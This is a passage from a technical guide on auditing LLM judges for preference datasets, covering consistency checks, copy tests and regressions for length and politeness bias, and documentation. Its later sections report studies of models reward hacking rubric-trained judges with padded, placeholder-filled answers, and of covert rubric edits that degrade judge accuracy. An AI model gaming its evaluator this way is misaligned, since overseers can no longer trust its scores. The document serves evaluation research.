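Suppose a judge gives the same answer 97% of the time on repeats and 92% of the time across wordings. The effect of changing the wording is then −5 percentage points. The researchers don't interpret this effect for a judge that agrees with itself on repeats less than 90% of the time, because its consistency has too little room to fall.

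Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them by more than the threshold the researchers had set for a meaningful effect. Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 was the least stable task, with an effect roughly three times the next largest. It was still the least stable on a two-level scale, so the number of options doesn't fully explain the instability. "Coherent" is also vaguer than "factually correct". These results support using narrow yes/no criteria in a rubric. They also mean that a team shouldn't reword its prompt during a run, even to tidy it.

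Changing the judge usually matters more than changing the prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models on 600 difficult questions, each with the correct answer and a candidate answer to mark right or wrong. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt, the model or the amount of reasoning.

The kind of mistake did change, as measured by leniency, which the paper defines as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 points, and switching models shifted it by up to 56.1. But a judge with 96.5% accuracy makes only about 21 errors on 600 questions, so 28.9 points is about six errors. The accuracy figure may also be too high. When at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on an item, as they did for 553 of the 600, the researchers took the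 majority verdict as the truth, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct.

Still, a change in leniency partway through a run could matter for a criterion like C2. One judge might accept "magma, a kind of molten material" as an explanation for a seven-year-old, and its replacement might reject it. The labels would then follow two different standards, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

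### Revisions that look safe on a benchmark

A team that edits its rubric will probably test the new version on a benchmark with known labels, but that test can miss a loss of accuracy on other data. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found edits that roughly preserved a judge's agreement with benchmark labels but lowered its accuracy elsewhere by up to 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a conference abstract of the same work, notes that such edits can look natural and leave the criteria intact.

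The shift carried over to models trained on the judge's labels. These models won only about 40% of comparisons with models trained on labels from the original rubric on the affected kinds of request. They also did worse on requests like those in the benchmark, where the judge still looked accurate.

The usual safeguards only partly helped. A majority vote of three judges reduced the 9.5-point loss to 5.8 points, but the 27.9-point loss only to 25.7. Checking the rubric on a second benchmark cut the helpfulness loss to 4.3 points and left the harmlessness loss unchanged.

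Ding and colleagues were looking for harmful edits, so these are worst cases rather than the typical effects of an ordinary revision. Even for a team revising in good faith, though, a benchmark can't replace control pairs from the dataset itself. The controls should cover each important kind of request, and the team should check accuracy separately for each, because an average over summaries, recipes and safety questions can stay level while accuracy on one of them gets much worse. It also helps to read the labels that flipped. If nearly all of them moved towards shorter answers, or towards longer ones, the edit has probably changed more than its author intended.

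### Consistent and wrong

A judge that always picked the longer answer would pass every consistency check in this procedure, because it would label a pair the same way when the pair was repeated or judged under a reworded prompt.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) reported a less extreme case with two small judges that run on a local computer. A very small language model wrote 300 answers to 100 questions, and nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100. Both judges scored every answer three times under the same rubric.

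| Judge | Identical scores in all three runs | Correlation with human scores | Average error | Average excess over human scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points | 23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points | 9.5 points |

The more consistent judge was less accurate. Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain the low correlations, because their own scores correlated at 0.967 on average. Both judges are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, and the study tested scores rather than preferences, so the results are weak evidence about current strong judges. But they do show that a fixed rubric and repeatable verdicts aren't enough to make a judge accurate, which is why the run needs pairs labelled by people as well as repeats.

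The number of such pairs to use depends on the precision the team needs. If the judge agrees with people on 90% of 200 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus four points. A sample of that size would reveal a badly wrong judge, but not a decline from 90% to 88%. The team should also check whether the people agree with one another. Where they don't, the criterion may be ambiguous, and a judge's failure to match the majority is weaker evidence that the judge is wrong.

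Few researchers seem to validate their LLM judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly checked it against human judgment.

### What to document

Someone who downloads a preference dataset can't repeat these checks without knowing how the labels were produced. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for people who use LLM judges to answer about their evaluations. The questions cover the evaluation's purpose and criteria, along with technical details such as the model version, the date of access and the full prompt. Several concern changes in the standard, including whether the criteria changed after the team had tuned the judge, when the tuning stopped, and what plans there are for maintaining or retiring the system.

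For a preference dataset, some of the record has to accompany each label:

- the rubric version, and the exact text of any criteria specific to the request
- the judge's version, the prompt version and the date
- the verdict on each criterion, with the evidence for it, and the order in which any options or answers appeared
- the final label, or the reason there isn't one

The rest belongs in a description of the whole dataset. It should give the flip rate on repeated pairs, the agreement with people for each kind of request, and the number of pairs behind each figure. It should also say who wrote the rubric, what the criteria are known to miss, and how many labels each revision changed. If the team derived its criteria from older preference datasets, the description should name them and say whether people, reward models or LLM judges supplied the labels, so that later users who suspect a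 bias toward longer responses can trace it to its source.

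## Testing whether length and politeness still affect the labels

A team can use two tests to check whether its judge favoured long or courteous answers, which even thorough documentation of the dataset may not reveal. In a copy test, the team adds padding or courtesy to an answer and has the judge compare the result with the original. The team can also use a regression to estimate how much length and courtesy influenced the labels it already has.

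### Comparing an answer with a padded copy

The additions in a copy test must not change the answer's content or break a limit in the request, because either would give the judge a legitimate reason to prefer one copy. Answer A has 52 words and the limit is 60, so up to eight can be added. Here are three ways to use them.

| Words added to answer A | What they contribute | Which copy should win |
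| --- | --- | --- |
| "What a wonderful question! I hope this helps!" | Courtesy | Neither |
| "So melted rock comes out of the volcano." | Padding, since A's first sentence already makes this point | Neither, or the original |
| "Old volcano ash makes good soil for farming." | The main point that A left out | The longer copy |

The farmland sentence shows whether the judge is calling every pair a tie. A judge that did so would do well on the courtesy and padding tests but would be useless for labelling.

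The team needs a few hundred such pairs from many different requests, with the altered copy first in half of them. If a language model writes the additions, a program should count the words afterwards. *Judging the Judges* reports that when a model was asked to expand 50 short answers, 16 of the expansions were shorter than the originals.

Suppose the padded copy wins 120 of 200 comparisons when the judge has no rubric and 104 of 200 when it has one. (These numbers are invented.) If padding made no difference, the padded copy would win about half the time, with a standard error of

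√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200),

or about 3.5 percentage points. The result without a rubric, 60%, is nearly three standard errors above 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result with the rubric, 52%, is only about half a standard error above.

This doesn't prove that the rubric removed the bias, because a true win rate of 58% could easily produce 104 wins. To show that the rubric even reduced the bias, the team has to compare the two runs directly. Both runs used the same 200 pairs, so only the verdicts that changed matter. If 30 verdicts moved from the padded copy to the original and 14 moved the other way, the net change of 16 is 2.4 standard errors (16 ÷ √44), which is fairly convincing. If 60 moved one way and 44 the other, the net change is still 16 but only 1.6 standard errors. Estimating a single win rate with a margin of error of three points takes about 1,070 pairs.

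With a rubric like C1 to C6, most copy tests should end in ties, because both copies ought to get the same verdict on every criterion. The team can then ignore the ties and compute

z = (W − L) ÷ √(W + L),

where W and L are the padded copy's wins and losses. A result of 35 wins, 15 losses and 150 ties gives 2.8, the same as 120 wins and 80 losses. The evidence of bias is equally strong, but the bias decides far fewer verdicts. The verdicts on individual criteria are worth checking too. If an opening compliment often turns a fail on one criterion into a pass, the team knows which criterion to reword.

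The answers in a copy test are identical in substance, so even a faint preference can decide the result. Most real pairs differ in ways that matter more, so a 60% win rate in the test doesn't mean that the bias has corrupted 10% of the dataset. JudgeBiasBench comes closer to measuring the bias's effect on real labels, because it adds the surface feature to the worse of two different answers. A team can do the same with the control pairs that people have already labelled.

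A result below 50% can reflect either a real fault in the response or a bias against length or politeness. A redundant sentence is a small fault, so a judge that marks it down may be right. But a brief "I hope this helps!" within the word limit is harmless, so a judge that consistently marks it down is biased against politeness.

### Separating length from quality in real labels

For the regression, the team takes several hundred pairs from the dataset and has people rate the quality of each answer. It then fits this formula to the judge's verdicts:

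P(first answer wins) = σ(b₀ + b₁Δquality + b₂Δlength + b₃Δcourtesy).

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and each Δ is the first answer's value minus the second's. Quality might be a rating from 1 to 5, length might be the number of words in hundreds, and courtesy might be the number of sentences that contain only thanks, praise or offers of help. Standard software finds the coefficients that make the observed verdicts most likely.

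- b₀ measures position bias. If it is above zero, the judge favours the first answer when the two are equal in everything else.
- b₁ measures how strongly the judge responds to quality when length and courtesy are equal. It should be large.
- b₂ measures the effect of length between answers of equal quality and courtesy. It should be close to zero, and a negative value means that the judge penalises length.
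- b₃ does the same for courtesy.

Suppose b₁ is 1.2, b₂ is 0.6 and the other two are zero. If two answers are equally good and one is 100 words longer, the longer one wins with probability σ(0.6), or about 65%. If they are equally long and one is a point better, the better one wins with probability σ(1.2), or about 77%. An extra 100 words therefore affects this judge's choice as much as half a point of quality.

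A raw correlation between length and winning can't show whether a judge is biased toward length. If the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, a perfect judge will choose it 70% of the time. Lin's exam study found strong correlations between length and score but no sign that the wordier model gained from its style. A raw correlation can also hide a bias. Under strict word limits, the longer answer might be worse in 70% of pairs, so a perfect judge would choose it only 30% of the time. A judge that chose it 50% of the time would be seriously biased toward length, but its choices would show no correlation with length.

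The regression depends on accurate quality ratings. If the raters themselves give longer answers higher marks, some of the judge's length bias will look like a response to quality, and b₂ will be too small. Careless ratings tend to make b₂ too large when longer answers are usually better, because they leave part of the real difference in quality unmeasured and the regression attributes it to length. The raters should therefore apply the frozen rubric criterion by criterion, and the team should average several ratings of each answer.

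The formula needs a separate term for length limits, so the team should add the difference in C1 verdicts. B, for example, deserves to lose because its 130 words break the limit. Without this term, the penalty for breaking the limit would push b₂ down and could hide a preference for longer answers among those within the limit.

If the good answers in the sample are nearly always the long ones, no formula can reliably separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. The sample needs some short good answers and some long poor ones.

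The copy test gives better evidence of cause and effect because only one feature changes. The regression covers answers that models actually wrote, including kinds of padding the team would not have thought to add.

### Length-controlled win rates

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced an earlier correction, the length-controlled win rate, for the AlpacaEval benchmark. It also fits a regression to the judge's verdicts, but without human ratings of quality. It then estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

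For example, suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons with answers that are 100 words longer than the reference answers, and the regression gives a length coefficient of 0.3 per 100 words. A 60% win rate corresponds to 0.405 on the scale inside σ. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.105, so the win rate adjusted for length is σ(0.105), or about 53%. This example simplifies the real method, which fits the length effect over many requests.

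The correction is useful for ranking models on open-ended questions, where a model could otherwise score higher just by writing more. It can't repair a preference dataset, because it adjusts a model's average and leaves every label unchanged. Without quality ratings, it also can't show whether longer answers won because they contained more. As a result, Hu and colleagues' brief answers received a corrected score more than three times the human figure.

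The correction is also unsuitable when length is part of the request. If a user asks for a 1,000-word report and gets 300 words, the correction estimates how the answer would have done if length had made no difference, which removes the penalty for being too short. For the volcano request, it would adjust for B's extra 70 words, even though they are the reason B should lose.

### Which remedies reduce the bias

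Most teams would rather prevent the bias than correct for it. *Judging the Judges* (April 2026) tested nine remedies on five judges, all 2025 models or older. In one remedy, the judge used a general rubric to score each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then gave a verdict that didn't have to follow from the scores. A combined remedy added step-by-step reasoning to the rubric and ran each comparison with the answers in both orders, recording a tie if the verdicts disagreed.

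The table shows how often each judge agreed with people on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of general questions. The last two columns come from the 50 expanded answers and give the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, rubric | Agreement, combined | Preference for longer, plain prompt | Preference for longer, combined |
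| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |

The rubric alone changed agreement by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance with 400 pairs. The combined remedy clearly helped Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it moved four of the five judges towards the longer answer, and the average preference for longer answers rose from +0.18 to +0.33. With only 50 pairs, the change for any one judge is uncertain, though the direction is fairly consistent.

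The rubric may have increased length bias because it told judges to reward "completeness" and "depth of reasoning" but had no criterion that penalised unnecessary length. A general rubric can therefore make length bias worse while improving agreement with people. The people who labelled the pairs may have favoured longer answers too. None of the remedies reduced the preference for length in every judge.

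Part of the gain in agreement came from ties. People called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called 17 ties with the plain prompt and 65 with the combined remedy. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie there is always wrong, and the combined remedy lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama. This drop matters less for a preference dataset, because a team can discard the pairs that get different verdicts in the two orders instead of counting them as mistakes.

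Reasoning alone raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. Zeng and colleagues found that reasoning made GPT-4 less accurate on the misleading pairs in that benchmark, so the effect depends on the model.

Formatting affected these judges more than length did. When shown the same content both as plain prose and with headings and lists, four of the five chose the formatted version far more often, with net preferences of +0.40 to +0.76. GPT-4o was close to neutral. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 73–97% for those four judges. That is a very small sample, and one of the two people was the paper's author. Even so, a copy test for length or courtesy should keep the formatting identical, and a separate test of formatting is worth the small extra effort.

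### Google's advice on auditing judges

In October 2026, Google published guidance on checking LLM judges. Lagonsin (2026) summarises it in three parts in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. The first is to have the judge score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. Large variations suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.

Next, teams should compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the usual one:

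κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose people accept 95% of the answers in a test set and a judge accepts all of them. The judge agrees with people 95% of the time, but chance alone would give the same 95%, so κ is zero. The correction can be large in practice. The best result in the table above, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 71.0%, has a κ of 0.549.

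The last part is to use several judgments instead of one. Each criterion should get its own call, so that polished writing is less likely to raise the accuracy score. At least two different models should also judge the same output, and disagreement between them is a warning that something has gone wrong.

These checks are sensible, but a judge with a strong length bias could pass them all, especially if the human experts and the second model share that bias. A team that follows Google's advice should therefore add a copy test to detect the bias directly.

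The number of examples needed also depends on the purpose. *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a Google guide for web developers, recommends comparing a judge's labels with human labels on 30 to 50 examples. That is enough to expose a judge that has misunderstood the task. In a copy test, 50 pairs give a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the test would often fail to detect that padded copies win 60% of the time.

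### How a rubric can create a length effect

A rubric can also introduce a length bias that the judge didn't have. Many rubrics consist largely of criteria such as "mentions the employer's contribution" or "mentions the retirement age". If all the criteria have this form and all the weights are positive, adding a sentence can raise an answer's score but never lower it. The judge can therefore favour the longer answer even when it applies each criterion perfectly.

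In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a model write rubrics using a prompt that describes a rubric as poor if every criterion takes the form "the response mentions A". But the same prompt also calls for a criterion for every element of a perfect response, including supporting details, which encourages criteria of that form. When the researchers later had a model refine health rubrics by comparing pairs of answers, the most common change was to require explicit statements or justifications (16.7% of changes). Only 1.8% of changes defined a scope, boundary or constraint. Requiring more explicit statements probably favours longer answers, though the study doesn't measure this effect.

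*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained models on medical and science rubrics and had strong judges compare answers from before and after training. The judges preferred the later answers when they used the rubric and the earlier ones when they didn't. Training had improved the answers mainly on completeness and on criteria that check whether something is present, but had made them less factually correct, concise and relevant.

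Judges without a rubric have their own preferences, so their verdicts don't establish which answers were better. But a loss of factual correctness is hard to attribute to preference. Stronger judges don't solve this problem, because they were applying the rubric as written.

If the request sets a length limit, C1 or a similar criterion removes most of the advantage, because each extra point leaves less room for the others. If it sets no limit, the rubric can require only the points that the reader needs and include a criterion such as "Every paragraph helps to answer the question". That criterion is more open to interpretation than a word limit, so it needs examples from the pilot.

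A brevity criterion can also be too strong. Suppose the volcano rubric gave one point for each main point covered and two extra points for using fewer than 40 words. Leaving out the farmland would lose one point but might gain two, so the omission could raise the score. C1 avoids this because an answer with 30 words gets no more credit for length than one with 60. The rubric can still favour an answer that is too terse, as the 14-word summary showed, but not because of the brevity criterion.

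The team can detect both problems by slightly changing the copy test. To look for a bias towards omission, it deletes a required point from an answer and checks that the shorter copy loses. To look for a bias towards mentioning everything, it adds accurate, related facts that the reader doesn't need. If the longer copy wins, the team should find out which criterion gave it the advantage, because the judge may have misapplied a sound criterion or correctly applied a bad one.

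### When a model trains on the verdicts

These biases are more serious when a model is trained on the judge's scores. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a request, a judge scores each one against the rubric, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. After hundreds of rounds, the model can end up regularly writing answers that benefit from a mistake the judge rarely made at first. The risk is lower with a fixed preference dataset, because the model can't keep trying new answers on the judge. It returns if a team trains a reward model on the dataset and then optimises against the reward model.

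In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed this process with two judges. GPT-4o mini scored every answer during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, scored the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. For the medical rubrics, the benchmark was HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 prompts with criteria written by physicians.

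Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Strictness alone can't explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions, because a stricter judge would have given lower scores throughout.

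Late in training, the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. On the science questions, every one reached the maximum length. The training judge rewarded the extra length and tidy structure, but the stronger judge did not.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is rubric dropout, which leaves out a random share of the criteria at each training step. The judge scores all answers to the same request on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Evaluations always use the full rubric. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well organised", earns nothing in training steps that omit that criterion.

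Suppose each criterion has an even chance of being left out. One answer leads its rivals on a single criterion with a weight of 3, and another leads on three criteria with a weight of 1 each. Both have an expected lead of 1.5, but the variance of the lead is 0.25 × 3² = 2.25 for the first answer and 0.25 × (1² + 1² + 1²) = 0.75 for the second. The training signal is therefore noisier when an answer's lead depends on one criterion than when it is spread over several. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

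The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out at each step | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Even with half the criteria missing, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by the end. Every peak is higher than every late score on the same benchmark, so stopping at the right moment would have helped more than dropout did. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements overstates the peak somewhat, but probably not by ten points or more. Stopping in time requires scores from an independent judge, and a team that has one can use both methods.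 Each setting had only one training run, so small differences in the table mean little.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If "clear" and "easy to follow" reward the same habit and each is independently dropped half the time, both are dropped on only a quarter of the steps. Dropping them together removes the reward on half the steps, and this improved the stronger judge's scores on both benchmarks at every model size.

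Dropout needs one exception for a rubric with gates. These experiments used weighted sums, in which no criterion is essential. If dropout removed C1, the word limit, from the volcano rubric on half the steps, a 130-word answer could win on those steps. The word limit should therefore apply on every step. A program checks it, so the model can't avoid it by writing in a way that appeals to the judge.

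### Telling good answers from better ones

Zhang and colleagues approach the same problem through the rubric's content. They start from a standard result about reinforcement learning. If training works ideally, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the answer's score and β controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. With β at 0.1, an answer with a score of 1.0 gets a boost more than seven times as large as one with a score of 0.8, and about 1,100 times as large as one with a score of 0.3. Errors in ranking poor answers hardly matter, because the model soon stops producing them. Errors in ranking the best answers matter a great deal.

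A short list of basic requirements can't distinguish among the best answers, because they all pass it. If the judge sometimes wrongly passes a long or confident answer, that mistake may be the only reason the scores differ.

Zhang and colleagues therefore refined their rubrics by repeatedly comparing the two highest-scoring answers and adding criteria that distinguished them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each version of the rubrics. On medical questions, the model trained with the first rubrics beat a stronger reference model 21.7% of the time, compared with 34.4% for the one trained with rubrics refined on four varied pairs of excellent answers. Further training eventually made the model worse even with the refined rubrics, but later than with the first ones.

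The researchers deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to pick the winners, so that the results wouldn't reflect differences between two judges. But if GPT-4.1 favors longer responses in both roles, added length would count as an improvement. The model's score on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. HealthBench is a more independent check on medical content, but it also counts satisfied criteria, so the model may have gained partly by mentioning more.

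Refining a rubric this way can cause the same problem the dietitians and teachers had earlier, when they added criteria about formatting and encouragement after reading answers that had both. If the better of two excellent volcano summaries also happens to be warmer, a model may add "has a warm tone" to the rubric. The pilot rule still applies, so a new criterion has to make sense to someone who has read only the request.

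### Repeating the tests after training

A judge that passed both tests before training may fail them afterwards, because training can produce answers that exploit weaknesses the test pairs didn't cover. For example, a test that only padded answers with redundant sentences would not show whether the judge rewards placeholder lists. Teams should therefore rerun both tests on the trained model's own answers, with a few changes.

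For the copy test, removing text makes more sense than adding it. An editor cuts the compliments, repeated points and empty headings that the model has learned to produce, and leaves everything else unchanged. If the judge that supplied the training labels prefers the original to the edited copy, the model has probably learned to write what that judge rewards. A second judge from another model family should compare the same pairs, and people should compare at least some of them.

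For the regression, each pair has one answer from before training and one from after, and the differences are always "after" minus "before". The team replaces b₀ in the formula with a term that records which answer came from the trained model. The new term's coefficient measures how much the judge favours the trained model's answers for reasons other than measured quality, length and courtesy. If it is large, the judge is responding to something the team hasn't measured, such as formatting or a confident tone. The quickest way to find out what is to read the pairs the judge got most wrong.

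It also helps to plot simple measures at regular intervals during training, such as the average word count, the share of answers that open with praise and the share that hit the maximum length. If answers to open-ended requests grow from, say, 200 words to 300 while human ratings of their quality stay level, the team should stop training and fix the rubric or the judge, even if the judge's scores are still rising.
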